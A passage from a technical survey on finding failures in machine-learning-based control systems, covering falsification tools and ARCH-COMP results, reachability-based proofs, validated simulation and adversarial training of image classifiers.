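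Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness value of untried inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates an input for which a low value is plausible. ConBO-LS, a method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, applies this to all of a machine's requirements together. Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many control points because the model then has to cover a high-dimensional space.

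Other tools learn a fast substitute for the machine itself. ARIsTEO, built for models that take hours to simulate, fits a linear formula that predicts the next output from a few earlier inputs and outputs. It searches for an input that makes the formula predict a failure, runs that input on the real simulation, and refits the formula if the failure does not occur there. This resembles the CEGAR loop of the previous section, but unlike an abstraction, a fitted substitute may miss real failures, so finding none in it does not prove that none exist.

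FReaK also refines a substitute, which it builds with a method named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. The method adds quantities to the description of the machine until its behaviour becomes linear. Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x². The rule for y is not linear, but adding the quantity z = x² makes every rule linear, because y becomes 0.5y + z and z becomes 0.81z. Few real systems have such an exact solution, so FReaK fits up to 20 extra quantities to its simulation data and accepts some error. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* that, because the substitute is linear, FReaK can compute all the states it can reach and combine them with the STL formula in one optimisation problem, whose solution is the run with the lowest robustness value. That problem contains yes-or-no variables,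 and Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* that solving it can take exponentially longer as the number of these variables grows.

CRLFal, introduced in 2026, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It builds the input signal piece by piece, simulating each piece before choosing the next. The reward estimates how much the latest piece contributed to a violation, so the program gets feedback during a run instead of only at the end.

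Coverage-guided search looks for controller behaviour that earlier runs did not produce. FalsifAI (Zhenya Zhang and colleagues, 2022) records how the controller's neurons activate over time, looks for inputs that produce new patterns, and then searches from those inputs for lower robustness values. Unlike most of these tools, it needs access to the network's internals. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumption behind all such methods, that exercising more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear. It lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

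A language model can also generate the control points from a text description of the requirement and the results so far. GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition, uses GPT-5 to generate up to eight candidates at a time. It discards duplicates and inputs outside the allowed range, then simulates the rest.

The table compares these methods on AT1, with input signals that stay constant between control points. Each tool had ten attempts. The results come from the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues, except for FReaK's, which come from the 2025 edition.

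| Tool | Method | Successful attempts | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | none | 0 | – |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing | 0 | – |
| ARIsTEO | linear substitute | 0 | – |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 5 | 1,131.7 |
| ForeSee | tree search and hill climbing | 8 | 472.6 |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10 | 30.7 |
| FReaK | Koopman substitute | 10 | 4.5 |
| GLLMPro | language model | 10 | 1.0 |

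AT1 is hard to falsify by random sampling because the failure needs nearly full throttle and almost no braking at several control points at once. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it spread its simulations over all ten transmission requirements, while the other tools had a full allowance for each.

### Searching for the most likely failure

These methods accept any failing input in the allowed set, even one that would almost never occur. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu.

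The method needs a probability for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. A search program chooses the disturbances step by step and receives the logarithm of each one's probability as a reward. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

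Suppose a drone is hit by three independent gusts whose strengths, measured in standard deviations, follow a normal distribution. The sequences (3, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both make it crash. The likelihood of a sequence is proportional to exp(−s/2), where s is the sum of the squared strengths. That sum is 9 for the first sequence and 6.75 for the second, so the three moderate gusts are about 3.1 times as likely as the single strong one. An ordinary falsifier would stop at whichever sequence it found first.

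The result depends on accurate probabilities. For example, if strong gusts usually come alone, treating the three gusts as independent could rank the two crashes in the wrong order.

### Results on neural controllers

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) tested four existing falsification algorithms and found that they failed on several systems with neural controllers. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) still listed only a few early attempts to design falsifiers for such systems.

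ARCH-COMP includes two machines with neural controllers. In the first, a network controls an electromagnet so that a floating magnet follows a reference position, which is the input. The second is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network (one that keeps a memory of earlier inputs). They have four requirements between them:

- NN: whenever the magnet is off by more than 0.005 + 0.03 times the reference, it must begin a full second within that tolerance in the next two seconds.
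- NNβ: the same, with 0.04 in place of 0.03. The looser tolerance makes a violation harder to find.
- NNx: with the reference held between 1.95 and 2.05, the position must pass 3.2 in the first second and then settle close to 2 within the first three.
- SC: the condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

Each competing tool attempts each requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. In the free format, teams choose their own control points within certain limits, while in the other format the organisers fix them. The table gives the number of successful attempts in the free format, with the mean number of simulations in parentheses. The FReaK and ConBO-LS results come from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). LLM-Falsifier, the language-model tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, did not compete and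 had only 100 simulations per attempt.

| Tool | NN | NNβ | NNx | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | not run | not run | not run |
| ARIsTEO, 2026 | 3 (25.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA, 2026 | 10 (198.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ForeSee, 2026 | 10 (72.9) | 9 (326.1) | 0 | 0 |
| ConBO-LS, 2025 | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FReaK, 2025 | 10 (2.0) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (45.1) |
| LLM-Falsifier | 1 (97.0) | 0 | 10 (1.0) | 0 |

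FReaK was the only competition tool to find failures of NNx and SC in 2025. It did not enter in 2026, and no tool found either failure in the free format that year. An engineer using only the 2026 tools would have seen ten searches by each tool find nothing, and might have trusted a controller with a known failure.

The means count only successful attempts, so a lower mean does not always indicate a better method. ARIsTEO's mean on NN is 25.0, compared with 38.6 for random sampling, but it leaves out the seven attempts in which ARIsTEO found no counterexample.

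In these results, how hard a controller is to falsify seems to depend more on the requirement and the allowed inputs than on whether the controller is a neural network. Random sampling found a failure of NN every time but never found one of AT1, which involves no network.

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) describes a newer substitute method that did well on the magnet. The method trains a small network to predict how fast the machine's state changes, then converts the network into an explicit formula. A solver uses the formula's gradients to find the input with the lowest robustness value. If the real simulation does not fail on that input, the method adds the run to its data and trains again. With a limit of ten simulations per attempt, it succeeded in all ten attempts on both NN and NNβ, needing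 an average of 3.0 simulations on NN and 2.4 on NNβ. On NNx it succeeded in six attempts, with an average of 4.8.

However, its inputs were less restricted than the competition's. The method has no control points, and its solver could change the reference at every step of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The competition's free format requires at least three seconds between jumps in the NN reference, and the fixed format allows only three constant segments. Kötz and colleagues report that their counterexamples change the reference rapidly, so the magnet never has time to settle. Some of these inputs may therefore break the competition's rules, which makes the comparison with other tools on NN and NNβ unreliable.

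The gradients also require an approximation, because minimum and maximum have sharp corners. The method replaces the minimum of a and b with

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb)),

and treats longer lists in the same way. For a = 0.42 and b = 0.50, this gives 0.41 when k = 20 but only 0.11 when k = 2, the value Kötz and colleagues used. A low k makes the search smoother but can make a safe run look like a failure. Running the real simulation catches this error.

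### A language model as the search method

LLM-Falsifier gives a language model the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs. For each run it lists the control points, the robustness value, some of the outputs, and the moment that determined the robustness value. In the run with robustness +0.42, for example, that moment is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. The language model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and this repeats until a run violates the formula.

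Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier with GPT-5 mini on 21 competition requirements. They ranked tools by number of successful attempts, then by mean number of simulations, and LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. On six requirements, it found a failure in the first simulation of all ten attempts. A language model can infer from the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" that full throttle without braking is the way to break a speed limit, whereas a purely numerical method has no information to guide its first run.

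A test with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, supports this explanation for AT1. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness values, the model needed an average of 25.2 simulations and failed once in ten attempts. When the prompt also included the formula and signal names, it needed an average of 1.4 and never failed. But on CC5, a requirement about a line of cars following one another, the first prompt succeeded in all ten attempts and the second in only five.

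The first-run success on NNx needs a different explanation, because GPT-5 nano also succeeded in every attempt with the bare prompt, which did not state the requirement. A simple default guess, such as holding the reference at one end of its range, might happen to work. The set-up may also have differed from the competition's. Replaying the inputs in the competition's checker would help to settle this. There is also no random baseline for comparison. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling as failing on NNβ, NNx and SC, but Khandait and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody ran it on those requirements in the free format.

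NN is the clearest weakness. LLM-Falsifier succeeded once in ten attempts, where random sampling succeeded in all ten. The limit of 100 simulations does not explain the gap. If random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average, each one has about a 2.6% chance of finding a failure, and the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − (1 − 0.026)^100 ≈ 93%.

Random sampling would therefore have succeeded in about nine out of ten attempts under the same limit. The name of a reference position reveals little about which sequence of positions will stop the magnet from settling. Each new proposal also depends on earlier ones, so the search can stay in an unpromising region that random sampling would leave at once.

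GLLMPro, another language-model search, did better on the same controller. In the fixed format, it found a failure of NN in all ten attempts, using a mean of 158.2 simulations, compared with 277.2 for random sampling. It also succeeded in all ten attempts on NNβ, where ForeSee succeeded in five. GLLMPro had a larger model, batches of candidates and a budget of 1,500 simulations per attempt, so these results do not show which of the differences mattered.

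Language models are also slow, with each GPT-5 mini iteration on the transmission model taking about 82 seconds. LLM-Falsifier needed one simulation to falsify AT2, a limit on engine speed, while random sampling needed 7.6. Avoiding those 6.6 extra simulations saves time overall only if each one takes longer than about 12 seconds.

These benchmarks have been public for years, so the language models' training data may include them or discussions of them. An unpublished controller would be a fairer test.

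### Flat values and mismatched scales

A search needs the robustness value to change as the input gets closer to a failure. Four of the transmission requirements say that the car, once it has shifted into a gear, must stay in it for at least 2.5 seconds. Gears are whole numbers, so the value takes only a few fixed levels, such as 0.5. It also doesn't measure time, so a run that holds first gear for 2.6 seconds can get the same value as one that holds it for ten, although the first almost violates the requirement. With GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier found no failure for first or fourth gear. FReaK found failures for both in every attempt, after an average of 8.7 and 2.4 simulations respectively, because it looks for a failing run in its substitute model instead of lowering the robustness value step by step.

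Signals with different units cause another problem. Requirement AT6a says that if engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four. A violation needs a quiet engine and a fast car, and the robustness value is the larger of

(highest rpm − 3,000) and (35 − highest speed in the first 4 s).

Suppose a run reaches 3,400 rpm and a speed of 30. The two numbers are 400 and 5, so the value is 400. If the next input raises the speed to 34, almost enough for a violation, the value stays at 400. The search therefore gets no information about the car's speed until the engine speed drops to nearly 3,000. Dividing each number by its limit gives 0.13 and 0.14, which puts the two signals on a similar scale.

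ForeSee instead measures one part of the formula numerically, treats the others as true or false, and uses a tree search to decide which part to measure. In the fixed format, it needed 108.2 simulations on AT6a, compared with 156.6 for random sampling. On two similar requirements, it needed about half as many simulations as random sampling.

### Control points that exclude the failure

A search can find only the signals its control points can represent. The two competition formats show how much this matters, because both use the same magnet and controller.

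NN was harder to falsify in the fixed format, where random sampling needed 277.2 simulations on average instead of 38.6. A violation requires a reference that keeps moving, and the format's three constant segments allow only two changes in 40 seconds.

NNx was easier to falsify in the fixed format than in the free format. In the free format, only FReaK found a failure in the 2025 competition, while in the fixed format even random sampling succeeded in eight attempts out of ten. The fixed format's first segment lasts about 13 seconds and NNx concerns only the first three seconds, so the search has only one number to choose.

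If a search finds no failures, engineers can reduce the risk of having missed one by repeating it with more control points, different spacing and a different interpolation method. More points make the search space larger, so each search should also get more simulations. The searches should also include abrupt steps in the input if the real machine can receive them, because a smooth curve through the same points may never produce the failure.

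### Hints that presuppose the answer

ATheNA lets the user add a hand-made score to the robustness value. Its team reverse-engineered the models to write one for every competition requirement. The score for the first-gear requirement doesn't use the robustness value at all. It steers the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50%, which is close to specifying where to search.

Despite this help, ATheNA needed 85.9 simulations on the first-gear requirement in the fixed format, while random sampling needed 20.5. On NN, the hint is to lower the reference position at 20 seconds. ATheNA needed far fewer simulations than random sampling in the fixed format (52.9 against 277.2) but far more in the free one (198.3 against 38.6). A hint that helps the search in one input format can therefore misdirect it in another.

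An engineer with a new controller would have to work out such hints before knowing where it fails. ATheNA's successes show what a search can do with an expert's help, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar system. A safeguard that takes little compute is to use some of the simulations for random sampling without hints. This would have found the NN failure quickly in the free format.

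## Combining simulation with proof for controlled systems

To prove a controller safe, a verifier has to consider all allowed starting states and inputs together. The *reachable set* at a given moment contains every state the machine could be in then. If no reachable set up to the time limit includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that period.

### Following every state at once

Verifiers can rarely compute a reachable set exactly, so they compute an *enclosure*, a larger set with a simpler shape, such as a box. At each step, the verifier bounds the network's commands over the current enclosure, bounds the machine's response, and uses the result as the next enclosure. Xie and Alanwar (2026) argue for soundness by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. If the enclosure at one step contains every state reachable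 at that step, the next enclosure does the same for the next step. When an enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system may not be able to reach that state, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Enclosures tend to become too large over time. Each one includes some states that the machine cannot reach, and the next step treats them as reachable. Take a machine whose state x becomes x + u at each step, with a controller network that computes

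u = ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x).

The command u equals −0.5x and the next state is x + u, so the state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that tracks only ranges finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this to the range of x, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. This range is too wide because the calculation does not account for u always pushing x back towards zero. After ten steps, the computed range is −57.7 to 57.7.

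Linear bounds preserve most of that connection. They place the first command within 0.25 of −0.5x, so the next state is at most 0.75 from zero. After ten steps the limit shrinks to 0.056, although this is still 58 times too wide. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses such bounds for the network and gives the upper and lower lines the same slope, so that the result can be used directly in the calculation for the machine.

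The shape of the enclosure also adds excess, known as the wrapping effect. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 times as wide. If each new box must enclose the previous box after it turns, then after eight turns the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

The machine's equations are a third source of excess width. Most tools replace them with a Taylor polynomial plus an error range, but a Taylor polynomial is most accurate near a single point, so the resulting enclosure may be wide. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times the true width. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole range, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times the true width.

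### Simulating before proving

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for proofs about neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools attempted its 12 benchmarks in 2026. Three of them look for failures as well as proofs:

- CORA first simulates random runs on most benchmarks. If a run violates the requirement, CORA re-checks that run with sound set-based analysis. Otherwise it attempts the proof.
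- CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to feedback loops, includes a falsifier that samples runs.
- JuliaReach starts from a chosen point, such as a corner of the initial set, and computes an enclosure around that single run.

The table gives results for six problems, with times for definite answers only.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
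| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | none listed | unknown |

In the airplane problem, the three velocity components and three orientation angles each start anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other six state variables start at zero. For two seconds, the sideways position and all three angles must stay between −1 and 1. JuliaReach found a violation on the first guess, which started every variable at its highest allowed value. The sideways position left its range within seven control periods of 0.1 seconds each.

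In the cruise-control problem, the car in front starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at a speed of 32 to 32.2, and then brakes. The controlled car starts between 10 and 11 metres along the road at a speed of 30 to 30.2. The gap must stay at least 10 plus 1.4 times the controlled car's speed for five seconds. Even in the worst starting state, the gap is 79 metres and the requirement is 52.3 metres, so the enclosures can grow considerably before they reach the limit.

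In the docking problem, a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. In the worst starting state, its speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate of the speed makes the proof fail. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure of the possible states "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities, which raises the worst starting margin from 0.007 to about 0.2. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement's nonlinear form, but the thin margin probably matters too.

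The pendulum controllers' names are misleading because they face different requirements. The "more robust" controller has to keep both angles and both angular speeds between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and it fails from the corner of the starting set where all four values are 1.3. The other controller has to keep them within wider limits, −1.7 to 2, for one second.

To reduce the excess, CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. Long runs with frequent commands are also hard, because excess can build up at every command. One benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, has 500 control steps, compared with 50 for cruise control. The results table marks the pole benchmark as proved by CORA, but CORA's team first shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, so the proof covers 2.6% of the original set by volume.

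### When a simulated failure counts as proof

A failure is harder to confirm for a machine that moves continuously than for a standalone network, because a simulator advances the machine in small time steps and estimates what happens during each. A reported failure may therefore come from an error in the estimate.

Suppose x starts at 1 and changes at the rate −3x, and the requirement is that x never becomes negative. The exact solution, e^(−3t), is always positive. The simplest simulation method, Euler's, multiplies the current rate by the step length. With a step of 0.5 seconds it gives

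1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5,

which looks like a violation. With a step of 0.1 seconds it gives 0.7, and the violation disappears.

A *validated simulation* also bounds the error of each step. Here the error of Euler's method is 4.5h² times x at some moment during the step, where h is the step length. Since x stays between 0 and 1, the error of a 0.5-second step is between 0 and 1.125, so the true value lies between −0.5 and 0.625. That range includes safe values, so the method reports no failure. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the range is 0.700 to 0.745, which contains the true value of 0.741 and is entirely safe.

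A validated simulation computes ranges that contain the system's true state, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up to account for rounding error. It proves a failure only if the whole range is unsafe at some moment. The ranges usually stay narrow because the run starts from a single point, so confirming a failure tends to be much easier than proving safety for the full set of initial states.

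*HySIA* (2017) applies this method to systems that switch between modes, and warns that ordinary simulation can give wrong verdicts. The organisers of ARCH-COMP's falsification category rerun failures in the same simulator, which may repeat the simulator's errors. Sasaki and colleagues describe a validated re-check for CORA and JuliaReach but not for CROWN-Reach, although CORA and JuliaReach confirm CROWN-Reach's airplane and pendulum verdicts.

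Proofs can have the same weakness. Xie and Alanwar prove properties of the step-by-step formula that a simulator executes. They explain that covering the continuous motion would also require a bound on the formula's error at each step and another enclosure for the times between steps.

### Searching a camera's mistakes where they matter

Cameras make these calculations far harder. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, and nobody has a formula for which pictures show a car. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) avoid searching all pictures by first finding when a misclassified picture could cause a crash.

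Their example is an emergency braking system. Radar detects obstacles within 30 metres, and beyond that the car relies on a camera and an image classifier. The requirement is that the car never hits a stationary car ahead. The method works as follows:

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car stops in time.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
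3. Keep the states that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the *region of uncertainty*.
4. Search for pictures from that region that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the whole system with those pictures, and report any crash.

The first two steps involve only two numbers, speed and distance. For the fourth step, the team generated pictures of a road from three numbers, which set the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They sampled 1,000 pictures and found the classifier AlexNet tended to miss cars near the middle of the road in dark scenes.

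When the car started at 25 mph and 40 metres, such a picture led to a crash and a robustness value of −24.60. At 28 mph and 50 metres the classifier also made a mistake, but the car stopped in time and the robustness value was 9.93. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than five metres away, which made no difference because the system was already relying on the radar. Testing the classifiers alone would have counted all three mistakes equally.

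The third step discards states that are safe with an always-wrong classifier. This assumes that a classifier that is right some of the time cannot do worse, which may not hold for other machines. For example, a car that starts to swerve around an obstacle and then loses sight of it may be in more danger than one that never swerved. In such cases, the search should cover every state that is safe with perfect perception. Dreossi and colleagues note that the method allows this.

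They do not expect to prove systems like this correct, but they suggest that the same division of work could support a proof if a verifier checked the simplified systems and a systematic method covered the whole region of uncertainty.

### Ruling out branches before searching

Reachable sets can also narrow a search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) analyses machines controlled by ordinary branching code, using a neural network to model the machine. In one example, the control program for a car engine has four branches, so over ten steps it can follow 4^10, or about a million, sequences of branches.

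RampoNN computes the smallest and largest command that each branch can produce. It then builds the sequences one branch at a time and computes guaranteed limits on the robustness value for each. If the lower limit is positive, every run that begins with that sequence is safe in the model, and RampoNN discards them all at once. If the limits lie on both sides of zero, it extends the sequence by another branch. Finally, a conventional falsifier, S-TaLiRo, searches the sequences that remain unsettled.

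The discarding works only if the bounds are tight, so Tsujio and colleagues use networks with polynomial activation functions, whose bounds are easy to compute. For a five-layer engine model, the enclosure had about 20 times the volume estimated by sampling, compared with about 18,700 times for a ReLU network of similar size. (The paper's text gives the polynomial network's excess as 19%, but its table gives 1,901%, which matches the published volumes.) With the looser ReLU bounds, RampoNN could discard almost nothing and ran out of time.

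The team also used RampoNN to repair a program. For 30 seconds, the program had to keep the car's speed below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 rpm. The first version had no branches, and RampoNN found a failure in 40 seconds. The second added a rule for speeds above 80, and RampoNN found a new failure in 64 seconds, caused by the switch to that rule. RampoNN ran for 17 minutes on the third version and found no failures. This doesn't prove the third version safe, because S-TaLiRo only searched the unsettled sequences and could have missed a failure.

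### The model and the machine

These verdicts all concern a model, and none of the methods proves that the model matches the physical machine. The competition's airplane model sets mass and gravity to 1 and does not model aerodynamic forces separately. Dreossi and colleagues used computer-generated pictures and linked them to distances by hand. RampoNN enlarges its enclosures to allow for errors in its model of the machine, but Tsujio and colleagues assume that the supplied limit on those errors is correct. If the limit is too low, RampoNN may discard a sequence that contains a real failure.

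Small modelling choices can determine whether a tool proves a requirement or finds a failure. In one benchmark, a controller must swing a pendulum to within 1 radian of upright in half a second and keep it there. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller responds continuously, and found a failure. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already noted that this assumption led to different results on the pendulum.

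In another benchmark, an aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below, while a neural network advises the pilot. CORA and CROWN-Reach both prove that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that fit the advice, but both find a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

Engineers can allow for some of this uncertainty by adding an unknown disturbance to the equations. The proof then covers every machine whose behaviour stays within the disturbance's limits, although the enclosures grow faster. One benchmark, a simple wheeled vehicle, includes a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run. Engineers have to justify the limits by measuring the real machine,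 and they can measure only a finite number of runs.

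## Adversarial training as repair of found failures

When replaying a counterexample confirms the failure, engineers have to repair the network. Adding that one input to the training data may fix little, because many nearby inputs can fail too. *Adversarial training* instead makes the search part of training. An attack repeatedly searches near the training examples for inputs the network gets wrong, and each update adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the inputs just found.

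Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and S for the set of allowed changes. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the most harmful change to each input. The outer minimum is training, a search for weights that keep the worst-case loss low on average.

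Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. (Certified training replaces the attack with a guaranteed bound.) One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of labelled examples.
2. Attack each example, using the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the inputs the attack found.
4. Discard those inputs and move on to the next batch.

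The third step treats the worst input as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima by showing that the worst-case loss has the same gradient as the ordinary loss at the worst input. ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily.

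### Repairing a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier with weights w = (3, −1) computes the score w1·x1 + w2·x2 and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The point (1, 1) has the label +1 and a score of 2, so the classifier gets it right.

Now let each coordinate move by up to 0.6. The score falls most when x1 goes down and x2 goes up by the full 0.6, so the worst input is (0.4, 1.6). Its score is 3 × 0.4 − 1.6 = −0.4, which makes it a counterexample.

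The repair adds half of that input to the weights:

(3, −1) + 0.5 · (0.4, 1.6) = (3.2, −0.2).

The worst input is still (0.4, 1.6), but its score is now 0.96. The point is repaired for every allowed change, because the worst case of a linear function is easy to find exactly.

The repair causes an error at a second point, (0.2, 1), which has the label −1. The old weights gave this point a score of −0.4, which was correct, but the new weights give it 0.44, which is wrong. Training on it next subtracts half of it from the weights, changing them to (3.1, −0.7). The second point then scores −0.08 and the first has a worst-case score of 0.12, so both are classified correctly.

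However, no classifier could protect both points against changes of 0.6, because the input (0.6, 1) is within 0.6 of each and cannot have both labels. Impossible requirements like this may account for some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

The attack has to run again whenever the weights change. Suppose the program reused (0.4, 1.6) for a second repair step. The weights would go from (3.2, −0.2) to (3.4, 0.6). Both weights are now positive, so the worst input moves to (0.4, 0.4), with a score of 1.6. The old input scores 2.32, so a program that tested only that input would overestimate the classifier's safety.

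In a deep network, fixing every stored failure can leave new ones nearby. Cascade adversarial training, a 2018 method, trained a network on multi-step failures collected from another network, along with single-step attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) cut the accuracy of a network trained this way to 15% with changes of up to 0.015 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under changes twice as large. Training on single-step attacks may also explain part of this difference.

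### Choices and their costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update, so training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. A single-step attack, which moves every input by the full allowed amount according to the sign of its gradient, reduces this to about twice as much. Mądry and colleagues point out that random restarts within a batch are unnecessary because each example gets a new starting point the next time it comes up.

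Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18 with each of more than twenty methods, using no extra data. The table gives some of their results. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unchanged test images, and *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks described below. Here it can change each colour value by up to 8/255, which is eight levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

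| Training method | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single-step | 1,996 s | 69.17% | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| NuAT (single-step) | 2,937 s | 80.98% | 50.10% | 14.41% |
| LIET (single-step) | 2,605 s | 80.68% | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 85.35% | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 82.36% | 50.49% | 26.90% |

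Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average as the final network. It adds about 1% to PGD training time and six points to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The single-step methods in the benchmark also use it, so the fair comparison is with the last row. LIET comes within half a point of that row on both datasets in much less time. NuAT does as well on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100, so a fast method that works on one dataset needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

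The user also has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, a method from 2019, makes this choice explicit by minimising

clean loss + β · (difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked inputs).

A larger β puts more weight on robustness. The balance between clean and robust accuracy can vary widely. In Pan and Yao's results on CIFAR-100, SSAT reached 66.79% clean and 18.83% robust accuracy, while LIET reached 50.47% and 26.64%.

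Better training can sometimes improve both clean accuracy and robustness. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that its method raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 points. The method trained against three PGD steps instead of ten to save time.

Adversarial training can also fail if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

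Extra training data can help, and some leading entries on public leaderboards use hundreds of millions of computer-generated images. Pan and Yao warn that training sets this large may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

### Sudden collapse after single-step training

Single-step adversarial training can fail within one *epoch* (one pass through the training data). Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 and tested it after every epoch with ten-step PGD. Accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The network still resisted the single-step attack used in training, so the training loop showed no sign of the problem. Researchers call this failure *catastrophic overfitting*.

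A one-dimensional example shows how a network can resist a single-step attack but not PGD. Let d be the change to an input, between −1 and 1, and suppose the margin is |4d − 2| − 1. At d = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is −4, so the single-step attack jumps to d = 1, where the margin is again 1, and finds no failure. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches d = 0.5 on its second step and finds a margin of −1. Training against the single-step attack would never include this failure.

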